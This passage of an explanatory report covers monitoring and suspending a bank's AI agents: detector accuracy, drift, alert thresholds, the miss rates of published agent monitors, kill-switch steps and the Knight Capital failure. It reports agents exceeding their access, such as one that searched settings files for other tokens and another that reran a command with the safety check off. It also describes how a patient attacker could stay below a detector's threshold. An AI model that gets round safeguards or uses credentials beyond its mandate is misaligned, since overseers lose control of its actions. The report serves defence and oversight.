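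Near-duplicate sessions can also inflate results. If sessions on the same task appear in both the training and the test set, the detector can memorise how each task usually looks. Zavrak's metadata detector scored 0.898 when he split the sessions at random, but 0.640 when no task appeared in both sets. When the detector used content, the score fell less, from 0.992 to 0.891. The same problem can arise with TrajAD's data, which pair each faulty session with the normal one it came from. If a pair is divided between the training and test sets, the model may be tested on a session almost identical to one it saw in training.

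Precision and F1 also depend on the proportion of anomalies in the test data. TrajAD's data contain equal numbers of normal and faulty sessions, and RAS-Eval has about six attacked sessions for every normal one. Precision and F1 would be much lower in a bank, where harmful sessions are rare. Recall and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless sessions a detector flags) do not depend on the proportion in the same way, so they are better figures to ask a supplier for.

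A method with a good AUROC can also be useless as an alarm. Dubey tested his method on AFTraj-2K, a collection built by other researchers, and reached an AUROC of 0.745. With the alarm set for 5% false positives, it caught only 4.8% of failures, no better than picking sessions at random. Most of the failures in the collection ended the session within three steps, so the running total had little time to rise.

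None of these tests used real sessions from a bank's agent. The closest were the tests on Advani's data, which include simulated banking tasks, and the TraceAegis test, which used an imaginary manufacturer's purchasing agent. A bank therefore has to test a detector on its own records. For the invoice agent, it could train on sessions from January to June and test on sessions from July to September that involve only suppliers absent from the training data. It would also need to add realistic frauds, including some that change only the account number.

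### When the language model changes

The accuracy of an anomaly score depends on its baseline, the record of normal behaviour used to compute it. Dubey trained his monitor on an agent that used the model Qwen 2.5, then applied it to one that used Llama 3.1 for the same tasks with the same tools. The change of model reduced the monitor's AUROC to 0.527, close to guessing, and it flagged 75% of healthy sessions. After he retrained it on the Llama agent's sessions, the AUROC rose to 0.885.

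*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) compared several versions of Anthropic's Claude on programming tasks. One version wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and another wrapped its output in additional data. In a bank, even a small, harmless change of format like this could alter the arguments of every tool call and set off a detector that checks their content.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes that when the supplier releases a new version, the bank should suspend the agent at once, discard the baseline, build a new one and restart the agent only after it passes validation. It allows no exceptions for the riskiest agents. Suspension would be tolerable for the invoice agent, but much less so for an agent that releases fraud holds. If the supplier lets the bank keep the old version for a while, the bank can first build the new baseline by running the new version on stored invoices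 in a test environment, then switch once it has enough sessions.

*RADE* (2026) compares the old and new versions of an agent by the share of test requests for which they choose different outcomes. If the two versions of the invoice agent choose different outcomes for 14 of 200 stored invoices, the drift is 7%. A person should review those 14, since the new version may have handled them better. But the measure counts only types of outcome, such as paying or escalating. If both versions pay an invoice but use different account numbers, it shows no change, so the bank should also compare the tool calls' arguments.

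Suppliers do not always announce changes to their models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same general model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

Even a dated release name may not fully guarantee that a model stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) repeated an experiment with the same dated release of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. An effect appeared in all eight runs in May and in none of the eight in June. The paper describes a silent update as the only plausible explanation, although a change in the supplier's other software might also explain the result, and this is only one case. *Test Before You Deploy* also reports a suspected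 silent change, because code from one model passed a test one day and failed it the next. That evidence is much weaker, since language models often give different answers to the same request.

The bank can watch for silent changes by running the same set of test invoices every night. It first needs to know how much the results vary when nothing has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites an earlier study in which the same versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers to 2.8% and 7.0% of repeated questions, respectively. If the invoice agent's results normally differ on 3% of the test invoices, one night at 4% is little evidence of a change, but a week at 12% would justify an investigation.

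### New tools, month-end and rarely used agents

Adding a new tool raises the anomaly scores of ordinary sessions. Suppose the bank adds a check of the payee's name between matching the purchase order and creating the payment. The baseline has no examples of the step to the new check or the step after it. With one added to every count, an ordinary session's score rises from 0.14 to about 3, not far below the suspicious session's 4.6. The bank can avoid many false alerts by collecting sessions with the new tool in a test environment and adding them to the baseline before the tool goes live.

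Workloads also vary with the calendar. *Behavioral Intelligence Platforms* notes that estimating probabilities over a fixed period assumes that behaviour stays stable within it. Suppose the invoice agent checks for a credit note after 2% of invoices on ordinary days but after 30% at month-end, when it handles a tenth of its invoices. A single baseline would put the probability at 4.8% and give this normal month-end step a surprisal of 3.0, whereas a separate month-end baseline would give 1.2. However, the month-end baseline would be estimated from only a tenth of the data.

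Some agents never produce enough data. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), which builds Markov chains from agents' tool calls, includes a type of call only if it occurred at least 20 times. That is a low minimum for a bank. If an agent takes a certain step after 5% of its calls of one type, there is about a 36% chance that the step won't appear after any of 20 such calls, and the bank could easily mistake it for something the agent never does. A step with a probability of 0.002 would appear on average once in 500 such calls.

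An agent that prepares a quarterly report may take years to reach even the minimum. The bank could combine its sessions with those of similar agents that use the same model and tools, but the combined baseline may miss behaviour that is unusual for only one of them. Separate baselines are hardly practical for the thousands of small personal agents at a bank like DBS. Fixed rules and narrow permissions are a better main defence for these agents because they work from the first session.

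If the bank automatically retrains the baseline on every recent session, a fraud that nobody has noticed becomes part of normal behaviour. After 200 undetected changes of bank details in the next 10,000 invoices, the estimated probability of that step would rise from 0.002 to about 0.01, and its surprisal would fall from 6.2 to 4.5. The bank should therefore keep the old baseline, compare the new one with it before switching, and have someone explain any rare step that has become common.

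## At what score should an agent be suspended?

A bank should suspend an agent when the expected loss from letting it continue exceeds the expected cost of stopping it needlessly. Harmful sessions are so rare that most suspensions under this rule will be false alarms, yet the rule can still save money. For weaker suspicions, the bank can use milder responses, such as blocking a single payment. A few kinds of breach should stop the agent whatever its score.

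### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a bank's agents together run 50,000 sessions a day, of which five are harmful. The bank's detector catches 90% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. (All figures about this bank and the invoice agent are illustrative.)

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 5 | 49,995 |
| Flagged per day | 4.5 | About 500 |

The detector's precision is 4.5 / 504.5, or about 0.9%, so more than 99 in 100 alerts concern harmless sessions. Catching all five harmful sessions would raise precision only to about 1%. Reducing false alarms would raise it far more. For half of the alerts to be correct, the detector could raise only 4.5 false alarms a day, a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless sessions.

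People commit the base-rate fallacy when they judge a detector by its error rates and ignore how rare the event is. To avoid this, *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of language models as monitors, calculates precision as if 8% of cases were harmful. None of the models it tested had both high enough precision and few enough misses for reliable use.

In *StepShield* (2026), a language model that judged agents' sessions caught 95.4% of the harmful ones and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the rest. Because 8.1% of the sessions were harmful, 60% of its alerts were correct. A bank should expect a far lower rate of harmful sessions. If five sessions in 50,000 were harmful, the same error rates would mean that only 0.17% of alerts were correct, or about one in 600.

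Other research detectors raise even more false alarms. On a second dataset, one of Zavrak's standard classifiers flagged 31% of harmless sessions. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites formal monitors that caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. At this bank, a 29.3% rate would mean nearly 15,000 false alarms a day.

### When a false alarm is worth its cost

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, sets out the general principle of choosing the prediction with the lowest expected cost. For a suspension, let *p* be the probability that the session is harmful, C the cost of a needless suspension and L the loss that suspension prevents. Letting the agent continue costs *p*L on average, and suspending it costs (1 − *p*)C. Suspension is therefore cheaper when

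*p* > C / (C + L)

If a needless suspension costs €200 and a justified one prevents a loss of €50,000, the cut-off probability is 200 / 50,200, or about 0.4%. The alerts in the example have an average probability of 0.9%, which is above the cut-off. Suspending on every alert would cost the bank €100,000 a day in false alarms and prevent €225,000 in losses.

The bank can do better by applying the rule to each alert instead of to the average. Suppose the 100 highest-scoring alerts include four of the harmful sessions caught on an average day. The other 404 or so then contain only half a harmful session on average, so each has about a 0.12% chance of being harmful. Suspending on those alerts costs about €81,000 and prevents €25,000 in losses. Suspending only on the top 100 raises the bank's net gain from €125,000 to about €181,000 a day.

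### When the assumptions fail

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. When a calibrated detector gives sessions a 0.4% chance of harm, about four in 1,000 of them turn out to be harmful. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that scores that only rank cases are not enough. Neither an average surprisal of 4.6 nor an anomaly score of 0.80 is a probability, so the bank must first find out how often sessions with such scores are harmful.

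The training data can distort the probabilities too. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains how to adjust a cut-off when harmful cases are more or less common in use than in training. A detector trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless sessions would have to output about 97.6% before the true probability of harm at this bank reached 0.4%. An output of 50% would mean a true probability of 0.01%, and suspending at that point would cost about €200 each time to prevent an average loss of €5.

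A language model acting as judge may also change its probability estimate when told how serious each kind of mistake is. Kudum, Corbett and colleagues (2026), in *When Policies Change Probabilities*, asked four AI systems how likely 720 software changes were to fail a set of tests. In some prompts, accepting a bad change was as serious as rejecting a good one. In others, it was ten times as serious, and the prompt gave the matching cut-off. This difference should have affected only the decision, but the stated probabilities moved by 14 to 17 percentage points on average, and not always in the same direction. Some of this movement was ordinary variation between runs, and for one system the researchers could not rule out that all of it was.

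The loss fell for all four systems when code applied the higher cost to the probabilities they had given under equal costs. A bank should therefore ask the judge only for a probability and keep the costs in separate code. However, this set-up rejected nearly everything when mistakes were expensive, so the test does not show that it is useful in that case.

L includes only the loss that suspension can still prevent. If the detector produces its score after most of the money has gone, L might be €5,000 instead of €50,000. The cut-off then rises to 3.8%, and suspending an agent on every alert would cost €100,000 a day to prevent €22,500 in losses.

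The rule also assumes that the bank has enough reviewers. If agents wait so long for review that a needless suspension costs €2,000, the cut-off again rises to 3.8%, and false alarms cost €1 million a day. A bank that can review only 100 alerts a day should suspend agents only for the 100 most serious alerts, even if others are above the original cut-off. Too many false alarms may also lead staff to bypass the control. OpenAI says it accepts slightly lower recall from its automated code reviewer in return for fewer false alarms for this reason.

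### Milder responses for weaker suspicions

So far, the bank has had only two choices. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) criticises cost rules of this kind for forcing a decision even when the prediction is very uncertain, and proposes handing such cases to a person. A bank has several other options between doing nothing and stopping an agent completely. The table shows how it might choose for the invoice agent:

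| Response | Cost if the session is harmless | Loss prevented if it is harmful | Best when the probability of harm is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observe: let the payment go ahead and flag it | €0 | €0 | Below 0.17% |
| Ask a clerk to approve the payment | €10 | €6,000 | 0.17% to 0.33% |
| Block the payment | €20 | €9,000 | 0.33% to 0.66% |
| Suspend the session | €60 | €15,000 | 0.66% to 2.1% |
| Suspend every instance of the agent | €800 | €50,000 | Above 2.1% |

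The last column applies the cost rule to each step up. Suspending the session instead of blocking one payment costs an extra €40 if the session is harmless and prevents a further €6,000 in losses if it is harmful, so it is worthwhile when the probability of harm is above 40 / 6,040, or 0.66%.

The figure for approval assumes that clerks catch two in three false payments, which may be optimistic. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which Claude Code, the company's programming agent, asked 1,053 paid testers to approve commands, including one that was plainly dangerous. Only 13.6% of testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

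If clerks did as badly as the testers, approval would prevent only about €1,200 in losses, and blocking the payment would be the better choice whenever either measure was worthwhile. But the testers were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic has an interest in the result because it offers an automatic alternative. A clerk who receives two requests a day and has to phone the supplier each time should do better.

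False alarms are much easier to tolerate when they block one action than when they suspend the agent. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an automatic check wrongly blocks 0.4% of the agent's harmless actions. If each mistake ended the session and mistakes were independent, about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions would end because of a false alarm. Instead, the agent receives the reason for the block and usually finds another way to continue.

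Repeated blocks lead to a stronger response in Claude Code, which stops and asks the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar check for its programming agent, Codex. The check interrupts the task after three consecutive refusals or ten in the last 50 reviews. Both limits would need adjusting for payments, since 19 blocked payments in one session would be alarming but could still fall below Claude Code's limit of 20.

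The bank should suspend every instance of an agent if the suspected cause, such as a faulty standing instruction or a corrupted supplier database, affects them all. If three instances of the invoice agent try to pay different suppliers into the same new account within an hour, stopping only one would leave the others exposed to the same problem.

### Breaches that should suspend the agent at once

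Some breaches justify suspension without a score, because they leave little doubt or undermine the controls that produce the score. JPMorgan Chase suggests that firms may prohibit some actions outright and require approval from two people for others. For the invoice agent, the bank could suspend immediately if the agent:

- tries to change or switch off the audit log, the gateway or its own rules
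- searches for passwords or access tokens, or uses ones that the bank did not issue to it
- reaches the payment system or the supplier database without going through the gateway
- tries to send customers' or suppliers' data to an unapproved address outside the bank
- tries to get around a refusal, for example by splitting a €12,000 invoice into two payments
- starts another agent without permission

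A single payment above the limit is not on this list, because the refusal has already prevented the harm.

Anthropic's account of auto mode describes agents that broke such rules with no sign of hostile intent. One agent got a login error and searched settings files for other access tokens. Another repeated a failed command with the safety check switched off. A bank should suspend the agent in either case, because it may already have access to systems outside its mandate, and the reviewer can establish the cause later.

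Anthropic has since added "hard denies", a category of actions that the automatic check should never approve, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A hard deny blocks the action but does not stop the agent. A bank can be stricter with an agent that moves money, if it keeps the list short and tests each rule for false alarms first.

### How weak signals add up

Dubey's monitor uses CUSUM, a cumulative sum, to add up small surprises within a session. The invoice agent's sessions are too short for that, but its bank can apply the same formula from day to day:

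S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

Here x_t is the day's observation, S_t is the running total and k is the allowance for normal behaviour.

Suppose the checkpoint normally refuses one of the agent's requests per day, and the bank wants to notice a rise to about three. It sets k at 2 and the threshold at 5:

| Day | Refused requests (x) | Calculation | Running total (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 1 − 2, raised to 0 | 0 |
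| 2 | 0 | 0 + 0 − 2, raised to 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 + 2 − 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 + 3 − 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 + 3 − 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 2 + 4 − 2 | 4 |
| 7 | 2 | 4 + 2 − 2 | 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 4 + 3 − 2 | 5: threshold reached |

An alert set to trigger at five refusals in one day would have missed this pattern. The CUSUM would have triggered on day 6 with a threshold of 3, but a lower threshold also causes more false alarms. If refusals occur independently at an average of one per day, a threshold of 3 gives a false alarm about once in 150 working days, and a threshold of 5 about once in 1,900.

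A patient attacker could keep the average below the allowance of two refusals a day, so that the total keeps falling back towards zero. The bank could run a second sum with a smaller allowance and a higher threshold, which would detect smaller changes but take longer.

### Published error rates

JPMorgan Chase expects that agents in critical services may need defined thresholds for pausing or restricting them, but gives no numbers. Anthropic and OpenAI have published error rates for the monitors of their coding agents.

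Anthropic's monitor works in two stages. A quick filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower check then re-examines what the filter blocked. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents and misses on 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. The last column shows the result if the bank's session detector had the same error rates and the bank suspended on every alert:

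| Stage | Harmless calls blocked | Harmful actions missed | Daily result at the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | Loss of about €620,000 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | Gain of about €170,000 |

The second stage misses more harmful actions but is far better for the bank, because it cuts false alarms from about 4,250 to 200 a day. These rates come from single actions in programming, so they are weak evidence of how well a monitor would work on payments. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 8% and 30%.

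Miss rates also depend on the test. In the study with paid testers, the monitor missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, measured a miss rate of 12% on attacks it had designed, and 7% after Anthropic improved the monitor.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests that needed review and that users had approved. The 0.9% it refused may include some requests that users should have refused, so this figure only approximates the false-positive rate. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent went too far.

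One example from internal use shows how much narrow permissions reduce the reviewer's work. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed within the agent's permitted area and needed no review. The reviewer refused seven of the other 720. The agent found a safer alternative for four of these and stopped to ask the user about the remaining three.

OpenAI also monitors its own employees' programming agents for serious misbehaviour. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions over five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity and none at the highest level. That is fewer than one alert in 10,000 sessions, close to the rate the bank would need. Many of the alerts came from deliberate tests. The monitor caught every case that employees had reported separately, but nobody knows how many cases both the monitor and the employees missed.

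### How to set the threshold

Before letting a detector suspend agents, the bank should run it in shadow mode, in which it scores live sessions without triggering a response. Because nearly all sessions are harmless, this gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate. To be reasonably confident that the rate is below 0.009%, the bank would need about 33,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms.

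For comparison, one of Dubey's fixed checks, which tests whether a tool's result has a form the tool can return, raised no false alarms in 1,825 healthy sessions. That result is still consistent with a false-alarm rate of up to about 0.16%, or 80 false alarms a day at this bank.

Misses are much harder to measure. If the detector misses one harmful session every two days, a random sample of 1,000 unflagged sessions has only about a 1% chance of containing one. The bank therefore has to rely on planted test frauds and on later complaints from suppliers, which it can check against the stored scores.

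The bank can also replay past sessions through the detector, calculate the total cost at each possible threshold and choose the threshold with the lowest total. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this as an alternative to using the formula directly. The bank should then test the chosen threshold on later sessions that were not used to choose it. A replay cannot show whether the agent would have stopped or tried another route after being blocked.

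A single threshold for all actions would be wasteful. The same paper notes that each case can have its own threshold when costs differ, and the documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, gives an example in which the cost of card fraud depends on the amount of the transaction. If a needless block costs €20, the cost rule gives these cut-offs for the invoice agent:

| Action | Loss that a block prevents | Block above |
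|---|---|---|
| Correct a supplier's postal address | €50 | 29% |
| Pay €500 | €500 | 3.8% |
| Pay €9,400 | €9,400 | 0.21% |
| Change a supplier's account number | €30,000 in later payments | 0.07% |

The loss depends on whether a change can be reversed as well as on the amount involved. An address is easy to correct, but a payment may be impossible to recover. For changes to account numbers, the cut-off is so low that the score may not matter. If more than about one in 1,500 of these changes is fraudulent, the average change is already above the cut-off, and the bank would do better to have a clerk check every one.

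Changes to a threshold need approval, because raising one can switch off a control without any change to its code. The team that runs the invoice agent benefits from fewer interruptions, so someone outside that team should approve any increase after seeing the replay results. Staff on duty should be able to lower the threshold immediately during an attack, with a review the next day. The audit trail should record the old and new values, the reason for the change and the approver.

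If a detector produces too many alerts, the bank should review the agent's permissions before raising the threshold. OpenAI similarly advises Codex users to widen the permitted area slightly for routine, safe actions instead of teaching the reviewer to approve noisy requests. When a user overrides a refusal in Codex, the approval covers only one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer can still refuse it. A bank could limit overrides in the same way, so that a clerk who releases one blocked payment does not also release the next.

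## How is an agent suspended without causing further damage?

To suspend an agent safely, a bank first cuts it off from other systems, then stops its software. The bank must also deal with unfinished work, such as payments waiting in a queue, and have people or simpler software ready to take over. An automatic stop can also do damage, particularly when the agent screens for fraud or releases card payments. Banks therefore need to limit how much each alarm shuts down, and to rehearse the procedure.

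### The steps in order

Suppose a rule breach or a high score has triggered the suspension of the invoice agent. (All figures about this agent and its bank are illustrative.) A separate program, the stop controller, takes these steps:

1. It marks the agent as suspended on the bank's register, so the gateway refuses the agent's next request.
2. It revokes the agent's credentials and any access tokens that still work.
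3. It pauses the agent's processes and those of its sub-agents.
4. It freezes the agent's queue of unfinished work and its memory, meaning the notes it saves in one session for use in later ones.
5. It copies the frozen processes, the queue and the memory to a store that the agent cannot reach.
6. It starts the fallback process, so that clerks know which invoices are now theirs.
7. It tells the agent's owner what triggered the stop, which copies of the agent it covers and what remains unfinished.

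Many servers restart a program automatically when it ends. If the bank ended the agent's process before revoking its credentials, a new copy could start and log in again. Ending the process also usually destroys the evidence in its working memory, which pausing it would preserve.

The controller should hold the payment queue at the same moment as it changes the register, because queued payments can leave while it waits for a slow server to respond. The controller also needs its own login to the payment system, because if only the agent's login could cancel the payments the agent had created, revoking that login would leave the bank unable to stop them.

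The controller should let a request that has already reached the payment system finish. Breaking the connection doesn't cancel the request, and the bank may not know whether the payment went through.

### Tokens that outlive the login

Revoking an agent's login does not always end its access at once. An agent typically uses its credentials to obtain an access token, then presents the token with each request. Some systems check only that the token is genuine and has not expired, without contacting the system that issued it. If tokens last an hour, a suspended agent could keep using one for up to an hour. RFC 7009, a 2013 internet standard on revoking tokens, discusses short-lived tokens as a way to limit this delay.

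Stephen T, the fraud specialist who responded to the FSB's consultation, wants systems to confirm at or near the time of each action that a credential is "valid and unrevoked (not merely unexpired)". He considers these checks light enough for payments because systems can store the results temporarily. But a system that stores a result for five minutes may accept a revoked credential for up to five minutes.

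An agent is harder to suspend the more services it uses. NHIMG, a trade site on the identities of software and machines, warns that stop controls tend to fail when an agent works across several cloud services that each manage their own tokens. The bank then has to revoke access in each service separately. A gateway that inserts the passwords for the agent avoids much of this work.

An agent may also have found someone else's credentials. According to the Reuters story in the Hindustan Times, US banks are studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's login. If the invoice agent had picked up a clerk's password, revoking its own login would not stop it from logging in as the clerk. The controller should therefore search the audit trail for every credential the agent used or read, and block those as well.

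### Stopping the model is not isolation

The quickest way to stop an agent from making new decisions is to cut its connection to the language model, but actions already under way can continue. The surrounding program may retry a failed request, a sub-agent may be running on another server with a different model, and queued payments will go out on schedule. Anyone who has stolen the agent's token can also keep using it.

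An isolated agent's model can continue to produce text, but the agent cannot move money because the gateway refuses all its calls, its credentials no longer work and other agents ignore its messages. The main cost is the bill for running the model. A bank that cannot immediately both stop the model and isolate the agent should therefore isolate the agent first.

To suspend sub-agents, the bank has to know that they exist. The gateway can require the invoice agent to register each sub-agent before the sub-agent makes a call, and record which agent started it. The controller then follows these links down from the invoice agent and suspends every sub-agent it finds. The gateway blocks calls from unregistered sub-agents, but the bank still has to look for their processes.

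The stop must also work without the agent's help. If it is only a message, the model has to interpret it like any other text. CNA reports the FSB's warning that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways", and an agent with the goal of paying every invoice today might pay the last two before stopping. A program stuck in a loop may never read the message, and an attacker who controls the agent can ignore it. The controller should therefore run on a separate machine with separate credentials, and the agent should have no permission to change the register.

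Asking the agent to stop can still be useful once the gateway is refusing its calls. The agent might use ten seconds to record which invoice it was reading. If it doesn't respond, the controller pauses it anyway.

### Three settled payments and two in the queue

In the earlier example of the daily limit, the invoice agent proposed six payments of €9,000, and the checkpoint released five and refused the sixth. Suppose the detector flags at 14:20 that payments 3, 5 and 6 are for three different suppliers but have the same new account number. The agent had copied that number from three invoices into the supplier records. The bank suspends both copies of the agent. By then, three payments have settled, meaning the receiving banks have the money, and two are waiting for the 14:30 batch.

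| Payment | State at 14:20 | Account | What the bank does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Settled | Long-standing accounts | Leaves them alone and checks the invoices later |
| 3 | Settled | Shared new account | Asks the receiving bank to return the money |
| 4 | Queued | Long-standing account | Holds it, then releases it after a check |
| 5 | Queued | Shared new account | Cancels it |
| 6 | Refused | Shared new account | Keeps the request as evidence |

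The bank can cancel payment 5 internally because the money has not left the bank. Payment 3 is much harder to undo. Under the European Payments Council's rules for ordinary euro transfers, a sending bank can request a recall within 10 banking business days for a duplicate payment or technical error, and within 13 months for fraud. The receiving bank then has 15 banking business days to answer, and it may be unable to return the money if the fraudster has already moved it. The invoice agent's bank should phone the receiving bank's fraud team at once as well as sending the formal request.

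If the suspension had taken 15 minutes to reach the queue, payment 5 would have left in the 14:30 batch and the bank would have had €18,000 to recover instead of €9,000. Instant transfers would probably not have been queued, since the money arrives within seconds. A bank that wants time to cancel a payment has to add a delay, for example by holding first payments to a new account for two hours.

If each payment carries the identity of the agent that made it, the controller can hold this agent's payments without stopping anyone else's. Otherwise the bank must either stop everyone's payments or let the false one through. Payment 4 may be genuine, so cancelling the whole queue, though simpler, could leave the supplier waiting for money the bank owes.

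The three altered supplier records could still mislead the clerks who take over. The bank should restore the old numbers from the audit trail, or at least lock those three records, before the fallback process begins.

### How to restart without paying twice

Suspending an agent can cause the same invoice to be paid more than once. A clerk might see that the supplier behind payment 4 is still waiting and pay by hand. If someone releases the queue the next morning, the original payment goes out too. The restarted agent might also find the invoice in its frozen list of unfinished work and create a third payment.

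A unique request identifier prevents duplicate payments. The gateway assigns one identifier to each amount the bank owes, for instance by combining the supplier's number, the invoice number and the instalment. The payment system stores the identifier with the result. If a second request arrives with the same identifier, the system returns the first request's result instead of paying again.

The model should not generate a payment's identifier, because it might produce a new one on each attempt. Clerks must use the same identifiers as the agent, or the system won't recognise a manual payment as a duplicate. The payment system must also store the identifiers for longer than any suspension could last. Some systems keep them for only a day, which is enough for a brief network fault but not for an agent that stays suspended over a long weekend.

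Payment 5 needs different treatment because the real supplier is still owed €9,000. If a clerk sends the corrected payment with the old identifier, the payment system should reject it because the account number differs from the one in the first request. The clerk first confirms that the system has cancelled payment 5, then creates a replacement with a new identifier that refers to the old one.

If a request's outcome is unknown, the bank can also use the identifier to look up the request in the payment system before paying the invoice.

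The checkpoint should apply the current rules again before any unfinished work resumes, because the situation may have changed. For example, cancelling payment 5 lowers the day's total from €45,000 to €36,000, and the bank may have reduced the agent's mandate since the suspension.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US broker-dealer, is the best-documented case of a financial firm failing to stop its own software in time. In 2012 it accounted for about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes the failure. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

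Knight used an automated router to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. The router still contained Power Peg, a function the firm had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had bought or sold and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

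In July 2012 Knight prepared the router for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting attached to an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician installed the code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

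The first warnings came on 1 August at about 8:01, an hour and a half before the market opened. An internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, staff generally didn't read them when they arrived, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, orders with the reused flag reached the eighth server and started the old function, Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending orders to the market after it had filled the customers' orders. Another part of Knight's system detected that the customers' orders were complete but did not pass this to the router. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. In its announcement of the case, the SEC (2013) says that Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market.

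From the start, senior staff could see a large position building up in one account. That account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not linked it to anything that could block an order. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so the person watching had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Because the account held positions from several sources, staff could not quickly work out where each one had come from.

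Knight's technicians tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked correctly. Incoming orders then started Power Peg on those servers too, which made the problem worse.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion more than it had sold in 80 stocks, and sold about $3.15 billion more than it had bought in 74 others. It lost over $460 million, or more than $10 million for each minute the router had run. The Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the losses nearly bankrupted the firm.

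### Which lessons apply to AI agents

According to a footnote in the SEC's order, one of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but the router had no such control. A bank can likewise have an effective kill switch for its trading software and none for the agent that pays its suppliers.

The case also supports stopping first and looking for the cause afterwards. The SEC found that technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. A bank should write that guidance for its agents in advance and allow the person on duty to follow it without finding a senior manager. It should also freeze the agent before changing anything, because restoring an earlier version could bring back an old instruction or a tool that the bank had withdrawn for good reason.

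The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The same comparison is easy for the invoice agent, which should create one payment for each invoice unless the bank has agreed to instalments. If it creates nine payments from three invoices, the gateway can stop it without checking whether each payment looks reasonable.

Other parts of the case apply less well to agents. Power Peg repeated one mistake, whereas an agent that is blocked may try something else. Disconnecting the router from the market would have ended nearly all the harm, but the invoice agent can also change records, send emails and give work to sub-agents. No adversary was involved at Knight, while the invoice agent may be following a fraudster's instructions. Knight could at least sell its unwanted shares, at a loss, but money sent to a fraudster may be lost entirely.

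The router and the invoice agent also differ in how fast they can do damage. The router made about 1,500 trades a second, so even a five-minute delay would have cost Knight tens of millions of dollars. The invoice agent cannot spend more than €50,000 a day, so a delay of a minute will usually do little harm. Limits like this give a bank time to stop an agent more slowly and carefully.

An agent may also do damage too gradually for anyone to notice. In American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* (the headline misreads the Wolters Kluwer survey), Meghji describes a "quiet disaster" in which a model makes thousands of slightly wrong decisions a day for months. He calls this a failure of monitoring. A fast kill switch would not help, because nobody would know to use it.

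### The case against automatic suspension

Suspending an agent may interrupt work that customers need. If an agent that checks loan applications stops, a family may miss the deadline for buying a house. If a fraud-detection agent stops while payments continue, the suspension may do more harm than the fault that prompted it.

Outsiders could exploit automatic suspension. If each suspicious invoice suspended the invoice agent for 30 minutes, even an unskilled attacker could keep it out of action for an eight-hour day with 16 emails. A more capable criminal might get a fraud-detection agent suspended just before sending stolen money through the bank.

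One faulty rule could also stop many agents at once. Suppose the bank suspends any agent that tries to send customers' data to an unapproved outside address. If someone updates the list of approved addresses and accidentally leaves out the service that delivers the bank's letters, the controller could within minutes suspend every agent that writes to customers.

The damage could spread beyond one bank. Stephen T warns that criminals might use agents to move money between many institutions within seconds. If those institutions all responded with automatic freezes and cut-offs, some could run short of cash or payments could settle late. He presents this as a risk for the FSB to watch and gives no example of it happening.

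These objections are strongest against a switch that can only turn an agent on or off, with no plan for what happens after the suspension. They are much weaker for the invoice agent, because suppliers can usually wait a few hours. Letting this agent continue during a suspected fraud would be riskier than suspending it over a false alarm.

### Smaller stops and safe states

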